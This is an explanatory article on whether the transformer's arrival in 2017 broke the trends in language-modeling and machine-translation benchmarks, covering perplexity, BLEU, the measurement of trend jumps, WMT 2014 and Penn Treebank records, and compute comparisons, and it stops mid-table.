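# How the transformer's arrival showed in language-modeling and NLP benchmark trends

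## The benchmarks, the models, and what would count as a trend break

The transformer is a neural-network architecture for processing sequences, especially text. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, June 2017) introduced it as a machine-translation system, and within a few years it had displaced the recurrent networks that had led the field. By 2017, researchers had been scoring their systems on shared test sets for years, so there is a dated record of the best published results before and after the transformer. The question is whether that record shows a break when the transformer arrived or much the same trend as before.

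Informed people disagree about whether the transformer broke the trend. Some forecasters argued in 2021 that progress had been smooth, since the record on Penn Treebank, a small newspaper corpus, kept falling at roughly its old pace through 2017 and 2018. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, credited the transformer with nearly two years' worth of the field's algorithmic progress, based on its compute-equivalent gain (how many times more training compute an older method would need to match it). Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained old and new architectures side by side and found that the size of the advantage depends on how much compute is used, in which case no single number describes it.

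These positions conflict less than they seem, because they concern different quantities. The best score on a fixed test can improve slowly while the compute needed to reach that score drops sharply. A smooth curve of prediction error may also matter little to someone who cares about what a model can usefully do, since nobody has a reliable rule for converting prediction error into usefulness. Still, most of the record before 2018 consists of prediction error, so it is the place to start.

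### Measuring a language model

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word, a piece of a word or a single character), given the tokens before it. Multiplying these probabilities together gives the probability of a whole text:

$$P(w_1,\dots,w_N)=\prod_{i=1}^{N}P(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

Researchers test a language model on text held back from training and record the probability it assigns to each actual next token. The cross-entropy loss is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss per word. Lower is better for both measures.

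Suppose a test passage has four words, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/5, 1/10 and 1/100. The four surprises are 0.69, 1.61, 2.30 and 4.61 nats. They average 2.30, and $e^{2.30}$ is 10, so the perplexity is 10. This means that on average the model was as uncertain as if it faced ten equally likely words. The word with probability 1/100 accounts for half of the total loss, which is why rare words and names matter so much on these tests.

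Character-level benchmarks use bits per character, which is the same loss with base-2 logarithms. A score of 1 means that the model is as uncertain about each character as about a coin toss. Even a small drop in this score is a substantial improvement. If a typical English word takes six characters including its space, a reduction of 0.1 bits per character equals 0.6 bits per word, which would cut word-level perplexity by about a third.

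Records are best compared in log perplexity, measured in nats, because raw perplexity distorts trends. A fall from 60 to 50 and a fall from 30 to 25 are the same improvement, a factor of 1.2 or 0.18 nats, but the first looks twice as big on a plot of raw perplexity. On such a plot, constant yearly progress in nats would seem to slow down, and a late trend break would look smaller than an early one of the same size in nats. Percentages also mislead unless one knows what they are percentages of. *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling* (Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues, 2013) reports that combining several models cut perplexity from 67.6 to 43.8, and describes this as both a 35% reduction in perplexity and a 10% reduction in cross-entropy. In nats, the improvement is 0.43.

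Even on that scale, equal steps presumably get harder as a record nears the lowest possible loss, which is above zero because no model can predict text perfectly. Nobody knows where this floor lies for most of these corpora. Ho and colleagues generally left it out of their fitted equations because they could not estimate it well from their data.

### The corpora

Five collections of text carry most of the language-modeling record.

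| Corpus | Text | Size | Vocabulary | Does long context survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | *Wall Street Journal* articles, lower-cased, most punctuation removed | 0.93 million training words | 10,000 words | Partly: articles average about 500 tokens |
| WikiText-103 | Wikipedia articles, lightly processed | 103 million training words | 267,735 words | Yes: articles average about 3,600 words |
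| One Billion Word | English text from a 2011 translation workshop | 0.83 billion words | 793,471 words | No: sentences in random order |
| enwik8 | Raw Wikipedia dump, markup included | 100 million bytes, 90 million of them for training | 205 symbols | Yes |
| text8 | Wikipedia text reduced to lower-case letters and spaces | 100 million characters | 27 symbols | Yes |

The first three use perplexity and the last two bits per character. Scores are not comparable across corpora, partly because the vocabularies differ. Standard preprocessing of Penn Treebank keeps the 10,000 most frequent words and replaces all others with a single "unknown" marker. The marker makes up 4.8% of tokens, compared with 0.4% on WikiText-103, and a model gets full credit for predicting it. Merity, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models*, built the WikiText corpora because they thought replacing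 so many rare words made Penn Treebank unrealistic, and because the large alternatives either had restrictive licences or had shuffled sentences.

Because One Billion Word's sentences are shuffled, a model can learn nothing from the previous sentence. The average sentence has only about 20 words. Penn Treebank provides an intermediate amount of context. *Document Context Language Models* (2015) gives an average of 502 tokens and 21 sentences for Penn Treebank's training documents. If the transformer's advantage comes from using distant words, it should be largest on WikiText-103 and the two character corpora and small on One Billion Word. If the advantage comes from making better use of large amounts of data and compute, it should also appear on One Billion Word and is least likely to appear on Penn Treebank.

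A large network can also memorise Penn Treebank, which has under a million training words, so scores there depend heavily on techniques that prevent this. In *Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks* (2017), Dauphin, Fan and colleagues reported that their network, which came shortly before the transformer, beat comparable LSTMs on both large corpora but overfitted on Penn Treebank, where the LSTM did not. A new architecture can therefore be a real advance without improving scores on the field's most familiar benchmark.

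Two other test sets measure abilities other than next-word prediction. WMT 2014 tests translation from English into German and French, scored by BLEU, which measures how much a system's word sequences overlap with a human translator's. GLUE (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), released ten months after the transformer, averages scores on nine English tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

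### How the three architectures process a sentence

A model predicting the seventh word of "The boxes in the old cupboard are empty" is given only the first six. To give "are" a higher probability than "is", it has to use the plural "boxes", four words before "cupboard".

A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is the recurrent network that dominated language modeling before 2017. It reads one word at a time and keeps a running summary in a list of numbers called the hidden state. It computes each state from the current word and the previous state, $h_i=f(h_{i-1},x_i)$, so the state after "boxes" comes from the word "boxes" and the state after "The". Gates, which are learned quantities between 0 and 1, control how much of the old memory stays and how much of the new word goes in. After "cupboard", a final layer converts the sixth state into a probability for every word in the vocabulary.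 By then the information that the subject was plural has gone through four updates, inside a state of fixed size that must also hold all other useful information. During training, developers pass the error signal back over only a limited stretch of text, so the network gets little direct training to retain anything older. *An Analysis of Neural Language Modeling at Multiple Scales* (Merity, Keskar and Socher, 2018) says this stretch was traditionally 50 words or fewer.

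A gated convolutional network has no running state. Its first layer slides a window of, say, four words along the sentence and computes an output at each position from the words in the window. At the sixth position the window covers "in the old cupboard" but not "boxes". The second layer does the same with the first layer's outputs, which extends the reach to seven words, enough to include "boxes". Every further layer adds three more. Each layer computes two convolutions and uses one of them, squeezed to values between 0 and 1, as a gate on the other. The smaller network that Dauphin and colleagues trained on WikiText-103 had eight layers with windows of four, giving it a reach of 25 words. It did better than an LSTM with theoretically unlimited memory, which suggests that LSTMs of the time got rather little out of distant text.

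In a transformer, every position draws directly on every earlier one. The model turns each word into a vector and adds a signal for its place in the sentence, because nothing else in the design registers word order. From each vector it computes three more: a query, a key and a value. At "cupboard", the layer takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of each of the six words so far and divides by the square root of the key's dimension $d_k$, which stops large products from stalling the training. A softmax function then turns the results into weights that add up to one, and the output is the average of the six values under those weights. For all positions together:

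$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

If training has gone well, "boxes" receives a large weight, and the information that it is plural reaches the last position in one step. Vaswani and colleagues ran eight such calculations in parallel in each attention layer so that different ones could pick up different relations. They followed these with a small feed-forward network at every position. Their translation model used one stack of six layers to encode the source sentence and another stack of six to produce the translation, whereas a language model needs only one stack.

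The transformer trains in parallel because the correct text is already available during training, so the network can process word eight before it has predicted word seven. A mask prevents each position from using the word it should predict. Before the softmax, the layer sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, which gives that position a weight of zero. One set of matrix multiplications then yields the predictions for the entire passage, and *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) notes that the result is identical to a word-by-word calculation. An LSTM has the correct text too, but it needs each state to compute the next, so a 500-word passage takes 500 steps in order. The graphics processors used for training are good at doing many calculations at once and poor at long chains of them.

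In 2018, Merity and colleagues measured how much the LSTM's step-by-step computation slows training. They replaced the LSTM with a quasi-recurrent network, which does most of its computation in convolutions and only a light step in sequence. With the same settings, time per training batch on WikiText-103 fell from 726 to 233 milliseconds.

Convolutional networks could already be trained in parallel before the transformer, and researchers were adapting recurrent networks to do the same. The transformer added a short path between distant words, as the comparison below shows. The entries give how each quantity grows, where $n$ is the length of the passage, $d$ is the size of the vectors and $k$ is the width of the convolution window.

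| Layer type | Steps that must run in order | Longest path between two words | Arithmetic per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | $n$ | $n$ | $n d^2$ |
| Convolutional | constant | $n/k$ | $k n d^2$ |
| Self-attention | constant | constant | $n^2 d$ |

The figures follow the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021). Vaswani and colleagues list a shorter path for convolutions, one that grows with the logarithm of $n$. That length applies to a variant whose windows skip positions.

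The last column shows that self-attention needs more arithmetic than a recurrent layer on long texts. With vectors of size 1,000, it needs half as much on a 500-word passage but four times as much on a 4,000-word article. Practical transformers therefore work within a fixed context window and cannot use text outside it. The parallelism also helps only in training, since a transformer still generates text one token at a time.

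The transformer's training speed matters as much as its use of attention for interpreting benchmark records. A team that can train faster on the same hardware can train a bigger model or make more passes over the data in the same time. A transformer might set a record because it predicts better at a given size or because its developers could make it larger, and readers can't tell which from the score alone.

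### Level jumps, slope changes and years of progress

A record series is the best published score on a benchmark at each date. It can break from its trend through a level jump (a one-time gain larger than the earlier rate of progress predicts), a slope change (a lasting change in the rate itself), or both. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which covers 38 technological trends and was last substantially updated in 2020, found that nuclear weapons caused a level jump, putting the energy released per weight of explosive about 7,000 years ahead of its trend. The printing press caused a slope change, cutting the doubling time of book production in Western Europe from 104 years to 43. The Fairey Delta 2, a British jet, caused both in 1956. It set an airspeed record 19 years ahead of trend, and annual gains rose from 16 to 129 miles per hour.

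"Years ahead of schedule" is the unit that AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* lays down:

$$\text{jump in years}=\frac{\text{gain over the last record}}{\text{previous gain per year}}-\text{years since the last record}$$

In the group's example, a metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new development brings it to 800. At the earlier rate, that gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years. Five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. Subtracting the elapsed time means that catching up after a long stall does not count as a jump. The group calls a jump substantial if it is at least ten years and large if it is at least a hundred. It calls a jump robust if a researcher judges it a clear departure from a well-established trend.

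The method needs at least two earlier points to define a rate. The researcher calculates that rate from the first and last points of whatever period they think relevant, rather than from a fitted line, and counts a faster trend only from the third point of the new run. This leaves room for judgment, which can determine the result on the short series of machine-learning benchmarks. For example, a gain of 0.4 nats one year after the last record is a jump of 1.2 years if the earlier rate was 0.18 nats a year, but seven years if it was 0.05.

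The ten-year threshold also fits language modeling badly. Suppose the record perplexity has fallen from 60 to 50 in a year. If the next record, a year later, halves that to 25, the jump is 2.8 years on a log scale. A ten-year jump would require a perplexity below 7. In raw perplexity points, a ten-year jump is impossible, because eleven years of progress at ten points a year would be 110 points, and only 50 remain.

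AlexNet, the convolutional network that won the 2012 ImageNet image-labelling contest and did much to start the deep-learning boom, mislabelled 16.4% of images, when every earlier entry had mislabelled at least 25%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates that the jump equalled three years of earlier progress in the raw error rate, four in its logarithm and six in its reciprocal. All three estimates fall short of the threshold, and all rest on two years of earlier data. A method can therefore transform a field without passing this test. For the transformer, the size of the jump in years is more informative than whether it passes, as long as the scale and baseline period are given too.

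The entries in a series must be comparable too. Some language-modeling records use dynamic evaluation, in which the model keeps updating its weights on the test text it has already processed. This can lower the loss considerably without a change in architecture. NLP-progress' *Language modeling*, a web page that collects published scores, marks many of these entries. Other records average the predictions of several models. A series that mixes either kind with plain entries can show a jump caused by the testing procedure.

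### What each hypothesis predicts

If the transformer caused a clean break, records on most benchmarks should jump within months of June 2017, and by clearly more than expected from the trend of the preceding years.

A delayed break would look just as sharp but come later, and at different dates on different benchmarks, because someone first had to adapt a translation model to each task and tune it. The old trend would continue through 2017, and scores on each benchmark would jump with its first competitive transformer entry.

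In a gradual shift, no single record would stand out. The slope would steepen over several years as developers found better training recipes and built larger models. The transformer's lead over a well-tuned LSTM would be modest at small scale and wider at large scale. This case is the hardest to establish from records, because larger models and pretraining on general text arrived in the same years and would also steepen the slope.

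If the transformer had no effect, its results should follow the existing LSTM trend, and LSTMs given equal data, compute and tuning should keep up with it. The second condition is needed because an unbroken trend is weak evidence that the transformer had no effect. Progress on LSTMs might have been about to run out, and the transformer would then have continued the trend without visibly changing it. Publication habits also smooth the trend, because researchers tend to publish a new method on a benchmark as soon as it beats the old record, even slightly. A method with much room to improve may therefore first appear as a small gain.

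## Translation scores on WMT 2014, where the transformer first appeared

Vaswani and colleagues built the transformer for translation, and they set records on WMT 2014 in the June 2017 paper that introduced it. On most other benchmarks, the transformer's first records came later. Researchers had been publishing WMT 2014 scores for almost three years when the paper appeared. The test sentences come from news articles, and systems train on about 4.5 million sentence pairs for German and 36 million for French.

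To compute BLEU, one takes, for each length $n$ from one to four words, the share $p_n$ of the system's word sequences that also occur in the human translation. The score is the geometric mean of the four shares, multiplied by a brevity penalty (BP) that punishes output shorter than the human translation. *TensorBLEU* (2025) gives the formula:

$$\text{BLEU}=\text{BP}\times\exp\left(\sum_{n=1}^{4}w_n\log p_n\right)$$

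The weights $w_n$ are normally all 1/4, and researchers usually multiply the result by 100. Suppose a system matches 60% of single words, 35% of pairs, 22% of triples and 14% of four-word runs, with no length penalty. Its score is 28.4, the same as the transformer's score on English-German.

### The record from 2014 to 2017

In 2014 the best systems were phrase-based, meaning they assembled translations from stored pairs of phrases. They scored 20.7 on German and 37.0 on French. In *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014) trained one LSTM to compress an English sentence into a single vector and another to generate French from it. This system scored 34.8, which beat their phrase-based baseline of 33.3 but not the best phrase-based system.

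*Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (2015) reports that a series of added techniques raised an LSTM system's score on German from 11.3 to 20.9. The largest single gain, 2.8 points, came from attention, which lets the network use information from individual source words as it generates the translation. An ensemble, which averages the predictions of several models, added 2.1 points and set a record of 23.0. Attention between the two languages was therefore established well before 2017. The transformer kept it and replaced recurrence with attention within each language.

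Three stronger systems followed. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) introduced GNMT, with eight LSTM layers for reading the source sentence and eight for writing the translation. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017) described a version of GNMT with fewer LSTM layers and added mixture-of-experts layers, which hold up to 2,048 small networks and use only a few at a time. *Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2017) presented ConvS2S, a relative of the gated convolutional language model, one month before the transformer.

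The table gives the scores and training compute that Vaswani and colleagues list for these systems and their own. Compute is in units of $10^{18}$ floating-point operations.

| System | Date | German BLEU | German compute | French BLEU | French compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT | Sept 2016 | 24.6 | 23 | 39.92 | 140 |
| Mixture-of-experts LSTM | Jan 2017 | 26.03 | 20 | 40.56 | 120 |
| ConvS2S | May 2017 | 25.16 | 9.6 | 40.46 | 150 |
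| GNMT, eight-model ensemble | Sept 2016 | 26.30 | 180 | 41.16 | 1,100 |
| ConvS2S, eight-model ensemble | May 2017 | 26.36 | 77 | 41.29 | 1,200 |
| Transformer, base | June 2017 | 27.3 | 3.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 |
| Transformer, big | June 2017 | 28.4 | 23 | 41.8 | 23 |

The big transformer's French score is uncertain. Vaswani and colleagues give 41.8 in their abstract and results table but 41.0 in their discussion, and later papers quote 41.0. The ConvS2S scores also vary slightly between versions of the paper. The revised *Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning* gives ensemble scores of 26.43 for German and 41.44 for French, and 41.62 for a French ensemble of ten models.

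### The jump in years

AI Impacts' formula requires the earlier rate of progress. The figures below measure that rate from the phrase-based scores of June 2014, when the WMT workshop met, to the best score before the transformer.

| Record series | Best earlier score | Earlier gain per year | Transformer's gain | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, ensembles included | 26.36 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
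| German, single models | 26.03 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| French, ensembles included | 41.29 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| French, single models | 40.56 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.5 |

In the first row, for example, the record had risen 5.66 points in 35 months, or 1.94 points a year. The transformer's gain of 2.04 points would have taken 1.05 years at that rate. Subtracting the month since the last record leaves 0.97 years.

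The transformer's German score jumped ahead of the earlier trend by about a year's progress, and its French score by less. If the French score was really 41.0, there was no jump on French, because the transformer trailed both ensembles and its single-model record was on the old trend.

Measured in years of progress at the earlier rate, the size of the German jump depends heavily on the baseline. It is one year if the baseline is the 23.0 of August 2015, but nearly 23 years if it is GNMT, because the ensemble record rose by only 0.06 points between September 2016 and May 2017. Progress probably hadn't stalled in those months. The single-model record was still climbing, and "Attention Is All You Need" lists no ensemble of the mixture-of-experts model. Such an ensemble might well have beaten the two listed for German.

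It is also unclear whether readers would notice a difference of half a BLEU point on French. GNMT's developers used reinforcement learning to raise their French ensemble's BLEU score from 40.35 to 41.16. When human raters scored translations of 500 sentences on a scale from 0 to 6, the average was 4.46 without reinforcement learning and 4.44 with it.

### The gain in training cost

The transformer stood out more for how little training compute it used than for its scores. On German, the base model scored almost a point above the best ensemble with one twenty-third of its compute. The big model used about as much compute as the mixture-of-experts LSTM and scored 2.4 points higher. On French, the big model used about a fifth of the mixture-of-experts model's compute and a fiftieth of the ConvS2S ensemble's.

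A moderate gain in BLEU can accompany a large reduction in compute because extra compute improved the older systems so little. Using an ensemble, with eight times the compute, raised GNMT's German score by 1.7 points and ConvS2S's by 1.2, and their French scores by 1.2 and 0.8. Matching the transformer this way would have taken an enormous amount of compute for the last point or two.

These compute figures are rough. Vaswani and colleagues multiplied training time by the number of graphics processors (GPUs) and by an assumed speed for each type, which measures how much hardware a system occupied rather than how much arithmetic it did. The big transformer trained for 3.5 days on eight GPUs, at an assumed 9.5 trillion operations per second each, which gives $2.3\times10^{19}$ operations. For the GPUs behind the mixture-of-experts model they assumed 3.7 trillion operations per second, but *Outrageously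 Large Neural Networks* reports 1.56 trillion for its mixture-of-experts language model with the most computation per word, and 0.72 trillion for one with 65,536 experts. Part of the transformer's saving therefore comes from keeping the hardware busy, which saves money but doesn't mean the model learns more from each operation.

The most quoted figure on the transformer's efficiency comes from a longer comparison. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, estimated that the transformer matched the 2014 LSTM of Sutskever and colleagues on French with 61 times less compute. They took $4.0\times10^{19}$ operations for the LSTM and $3.3\times10^{18}$ for the base transformer, which had reached the LSTM's score about 20% of the way through its training:

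$$\frac{4.0\times10^{19}}{0.20\times3.3\times10^{18}}\approx 61$$

This figure covers three years of progress, so it is a poor estimate of what self-attention contributed. The 2014 LSTM had no attention and lost points on words outside its vocabulary. The transformer attended to the source sentence and used a vocabulary of word pieces, which largely removes the problem of unknown words. It also had residual connections, layer normalization and a newer optimizer, all of which other researchers had developed in the meantime.

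The calculation also counts all of the LSTM's training compute, but only the compute the transformer used before it matched the LSTM's score. Models improve slowly towards the end of training, so this inflates the ratio. Hernandez and Brown point out the same problem in their main result, a 44-fold reduction in the compute needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet. AlexNet got within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes over the data, and counting only those 62 would lower the reduction to 30-fold. They nevertheless think that their method understates overall progress, because it leaves out the advances that first made a given level of performance feasible.

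The comparison with GNMT covers only one year and gives a factor of nine. That is closer to the transformer's own contribution, though it still includes changes in training technique.

There is no long record of training compute for translation, so the transformer's reduction in compute can't be converted directly into years of progress. For image recognition, Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy halved every 16 months. At that rate, the base transformer's sixfold reduction relative to the mixture-of-experts LSTM on German equals 3.4 years of progress, and its 23-fold reduction relative to the best ensemble equals about six. Both are well above the one-year jump in BLEU and the nearly two years that Ho and colleagues' pooled estimate gives for language models. But the compute needed for translation was probably falling faster than for image recognition.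 In January 2017, four months after GNMT appeared, the mixture-of-experts LSTM came within 0.3 BLEU points of GNMT's German ensemble with a ninth of the training compute.

### Recurrent networks with the transformer's training techniques

The transformer arrived with a set of training techniques that would work on other networks too. Chen, Firat and colleagues (2018), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, tried them on an LSTM. The team worked at Google and included two of the transformer's inventors, Llion Jones and Niki Parmar. Starting from GNMT, they redesigned the encoder (the half that reads the source) and added several features:

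- multi-head attention to the source sentence, which runs several attention calculations side by side
- layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range
- label smoothing, which trains the model to be slightly less than certain of the correct word
- synchronous training, in which all GPUs update the model together, with a learning rate that rises gradually at the start

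They called the result RNMT+. They then trained RNMT+, ConvS2S and the transformer in the same software on the same prepared data, and scored all three the same way.

| Model | German BLEU | French BLEU | GPUs | Hours, German | Hours, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvS2S | 25.01 | 39.49 | 32 | 20 | 438 |
| Transformer, base | 27.26 | 39.43 | 16 | 17 | 90 |
| Transformer, big | 27.94 | 40.73 | 16 | 48 | 120 |
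| RNMT+ | 28.49 | 41.00 | 32 | 40 | 120 |

Ten months after the transformer's release, RNMT+, an LSTM model, scored slightly higher than the big transformer on both languages. It also beat the single-model German score of GNMT, an earlier recurrent model, by 3.8 points. Part of that gain came from its larger size (379 million parameters against GNMT's 278 million) rather than from training technique.

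The transformer still needed less GPU time to train. On French, RNMT+ trained for the same number of hours but on twice as many GPUs, and on German it used about 1.7 times as many GPU-hours. But by Chen and colleagues' count, RNMT+ needed slightly less arithmetic per sentence pair, 28.1 billion operations against the transformer's 31.2 billion, and a similar number of passes over the data. At this scale, the transformer's advantage over a well-tuned LSTM was that its operations ran faster.

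To see which techniques mattered, Chen and colleagues removed them one at a time on French. Without multi-head attention, RNMT+ lost 0.6 points and the transformer lost 0.9. Without label smoothing, RNMT+ lost 0.7 and the transformer lost 0.2. Without synchronous training, RNMT+ lost 1.3 points and the transformer's training collapsed. Neither model could be trained at all without layer normalization. The transformer thus depended on these techniques at least as much as the LSTM-based RNMT+ did.

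Vaswani and colleagues had found something similar in their ablations on an older German test set, where the base model scored 25.8 BLEU. Reducing the attention heads from eight to one lowered the score by 0.9 points, and removing dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, lowered it by 1.2. Removing label smoothing lowered BLEU by 0.5 points but improved perplexity from 4.92 to 4.67. GNMT's reinforcement learning likewise raised BLEU on French but worsened perplexity. Some of the progress in translation scores therefore came from techniques that would worsen results on language-modeling benchmarks.

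Chen and colleagues also built hybrids. A transformer encoder with an RNMT+ decoder (the half that writes the translation) scored 41.12 on French, slightly above either original model. An RNMT+ encoder with a transformer decoder scored only 39.92. When they combined both kinds of layer in the encoder and kept the recurrent decoder, the best results rose to 28.84 on German and 41.67 on French. Self-attention was evidently most useful for reading a complete sentence, while recurrence remained competitive for writing one word after another. A language model also writes one word after another, so the transformer's success in translation gave no strong reason to expect equal success in language modeling.

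### What followed without a new architecture

Among systems restricted to the standard training data, the German record rose more slowly after June 2017 than before. It rose 0.9 points in the transformer's first year, compared with 1.9 points a year before that. Two modified transformers reached 28.9 and 29.2, and then *Scaling Neural Machine Translation* (Ott, Edunov and colleagues, 2018) reported 29.3 with the unmodified big transformer. The same paper reported 43.2 on French, which is 1.4 or 2.2 points above the original transformer, depending on which of the original's two scores one accepts.

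Ott and colleagues changed only the training procedure. They stored most numbers in 16 bits instead of 32, enlarged each batch from about 25,000 to 400,000 words and word pieces, and doubled the learning rate. On the same eight GPUs, the time to reach a fixed validation loss fell from 1,429 minutes to 294. With 128 GPUs it fell to 32 minutes. The full run behind the German record took 85 minutes, or about 180 GPU-hours, while the original transformer took 670 on slower chips. Within a year, engineering had thus produced a further speedup about as large as the transformer's over its single-model rivals.

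The largest rise in the German series came from added data. In *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale* (2018), a Facebook team used a reverse model to translate into English 226 million German sentences that had no English counterpart. They added these artificial pairs to the real ones and trained an ordinary big transformer on the mixture. The German score reached 35.0 and the French score 45.6.

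The German result is 5.2 points above Ott and colleagues' best score with extra data, 29.8, a gain that would have taken about 2.5 years at the pre-2017 rate. The lead over DeepL, a commercial service with its own high-quality training data, was only 1.7 points, since DeepL had already scored 33.3. In a companion experiment to isolate the effect of the added text, the model scored 30.9 with real sentence pairs alone and 34.5 with 24 million artificial pairs added.

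BLEU may overstate the gains from back-translation. Some English sentences in the WMT test sets were translated from German, so they and their German originals resemble the artificial pairs used in training. *On The Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems Trained With Back-Translation* (2019) found that Facebook's 2018 entry gained mostly on these sentences, and that many rivals beat it on sentences originally written in English. Human judges still ranked that entry first, so the improvement was not just an artefact of the test.

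### How far the scores are comparable

All these record series compare BLEU scores from different papers, but Post (2018) showed in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* that a BLEU point in one paper often does not equal a point in another. Before counting matches, a researcher has to split the machine translation and the reference translation into words, and may also lower-case them or break up compounds. Counting "rich-text" as two words instead of one, for example, changes the number of possible matches.

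Post took one system's output from 2017 and scored it under several common conventions. For English-German the results ranged from 25.8 to 26.6, and the widest gap for any language pair was 1.8 points. Lower-casing added about half a point more. Post could not work out from the papers which convention was used to score GNMT or the transformer. The 2014 German test set also has two versions, with 2,737 and 3,004 sentences, and many papers do not specify which they used.

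Post's remedy was SacreBLEU, a program that fetches the test set, splits the words itself and prints its settings. Under SacreBLEU, Ott and colleagues' German score drops from 29.3 to 28.6 and their French score from 43.2 to 41.4. The 1.8-point French drop is more than three times the margin by which the transformer beat the best earlier ensemble. Researchers still commonly copied scores from older papers. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (2021), a review of 769 papers, found that the practice was rare before 2015 and that some authors were still comparing incompatible scores in 2020.

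Vaswani and colleagues describe the transformer's German training data as the WMT 2014 set, but Ott and colleagues state that it was the 2016 set and that ConvS2S used the 2014 one. *Accelerating Neural Transformer via an Average Attention Network* (2018), which introduced a faster variant, reports that a transformer with the base model's dimensions, trained on a single GPU, scored 26.37 on German. This was level with the best ensemble of 2017 but below the 27.3 originally reported for the base model.

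The runs by Chen and colleagues are the best check available because they scored every model they trained in the same way. Their big transformer scored 0.5 points below the published result on German and 1.1 below on French. They attribute this to not averaging saved versions of the model and to differences in text processing, which alone could add about 0.6 points. Their ConvS2S scores were also lower than the published ones, so the transformer's lead over a single ConvS2S model was similar, at 2.9 points on German compared with 3.2 in the published scores, and 1.2 on French compared with 1.3. Inconsistent scoring therefore does not explain the lead over ConvS2S, but it could explain the French record over the ensembles, where the margin was half a point or less.

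## Penn Treebank, where no break is visible

Penn Treebank was one of the most widely used language-modeling benchmarks, and its best results came from recurrent networks both before and after the transformer appeared. The table lists the main results for models trained on Penn Treebank alone, given as perplexity with the loss in nats in brackets. Results with dynamic evaluation are in a separate column. *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (Merity, Keskar and Socher, 2017) lists most of the scores up to mid-2017, and NLP-progress lists the later ones.

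| Model | Date | Parameters | Plain | With dynamic evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large LSTM with dropout | Sept 2014 | 66 million | 78.4 (4.36) | |
| LSTM with variational dropout | 2016 | 66 million | 73.4 (4.30) | |
| Recurrent highway network | July 2016 | 23 million | 65.4 (4.18) | |
| Recurrent network designed by automated search | Nov 2016 | 54 million | 62.4 (4.13) | |
| LSTM with automated tuning | July 2017 | 24 million | 58.3 (4.07) | |
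| AWD-LSTM | Aug 2017 | 24 million | 57.3 (4.05) | 51.1 (3.93) |
| AWD-LSTM with mixture of softmaxes | Nov 2017 | 22 million | 54.44 (4.00) | 47.69 (3.86) |
| AWD-LSTM with direct output connections | 2018 | 23 million | 52.38 (3.96) | |
| Transformer-XL | Jan 2019 | 24 million | 54.52 (4.00) | |
| Mogrifier LSTM | 2019 | 24 million | 50.1 (3.91) | 44.8 (3.80) |

In the plain column, the record fell by 0.36 nats between September 2014 and November 2017, or about 0.11 nats a year. Over the next two years it fell by 0.08 nats, or about 0.04 a year. Progress on this benchmark therefore slowed after the transformer appeared.

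Transformer-XL, a transformer that carries a memory of earlier text from one segment to the next, was the first competitive transformer on this benchmark. In *Transformer-XL*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2019) claimed a record only among models trained without a final fine-tuning stage. Their model scored 54.52, and the best such LSTM in their comparison scored 55.3. The improvement was 0.014 nats, or about seven weeks of progress at the earlier rate. Fine-tuned LSTMs had already done better. Inexperience with the benchmark probably doesn't explain this modest result, because the paper's two lead authors had also led the work on the mixture of softmaxes.

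Combining the two columns would produce a misleading break. The record would fall from 62.4 in November 2016 to 47.69 a year later, a drop of 0.27 nats, or about two and a half years of progress at the earlier rate. The acceleration would begin within months of the transformer's publication, but all of the models involved were recurrent networks, and about half of the drop would come from dynamic evaluation.

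### How the LSTM improved without a new architecture

Most of the gain from 2014 to 2017 came from better ways of training the same network. The LSTM of 2014 and AWD-LSTM use the same recurrent equations, yet their scores differ by 0.31 nats. The main problem was overfitting, which regularisation techniques are designed to reduce.

The most important of these techniques was dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training. Ordinary dropout works badly on an LSTM's hidden state because it disables a new random selection of units at every word, which erases the stored information over a long passage. In 2014 Zaremba and colleagues therefore applied dropout only to the connections between layers. Gal and Ghahramani's variational dropout keeps the same random selection for the whole passage, so the same parts of the memory stay available throughout.

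In AWD-LSTM, Merity and colleagues applied dropout to the weights that carry the hidden state from one word to the next. They set half of these weights to zero once per training passage and left the LSTM's equations unchanged, so they could still use fast, ready-made LSTM software. They also dropped entire words from the vocabulary for each passage, and penalised large outputs and abrupt changes in output from one word to the next.

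Another gain came from weight averaging. Near the end of training, the weights keep moving around a good solution because each update uses only a small sample of the text. Merity and colleagues checked perplexity on held-out text after every pass over the corpus. Once it had stopped improving for several checks, they began averaging the weights from all later updates, and they used the average instead of the final weights. In these papers, fine-tuning means a second run that starts from the averaged weights, averages from the first update, and uses no additional text.

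A language model normally has two vectors for each word, one for the word as input and one for the word as a possible prediction. Tied embeddings use a single vector for both. With 10,000 words and vectors of 400 numbers, this leaves the network with four million fewer weights to learn.

Merity and colleagues removed these features one at a time:

| Feature removed from AWD-LSTM | Perplexity | Increase in nats |
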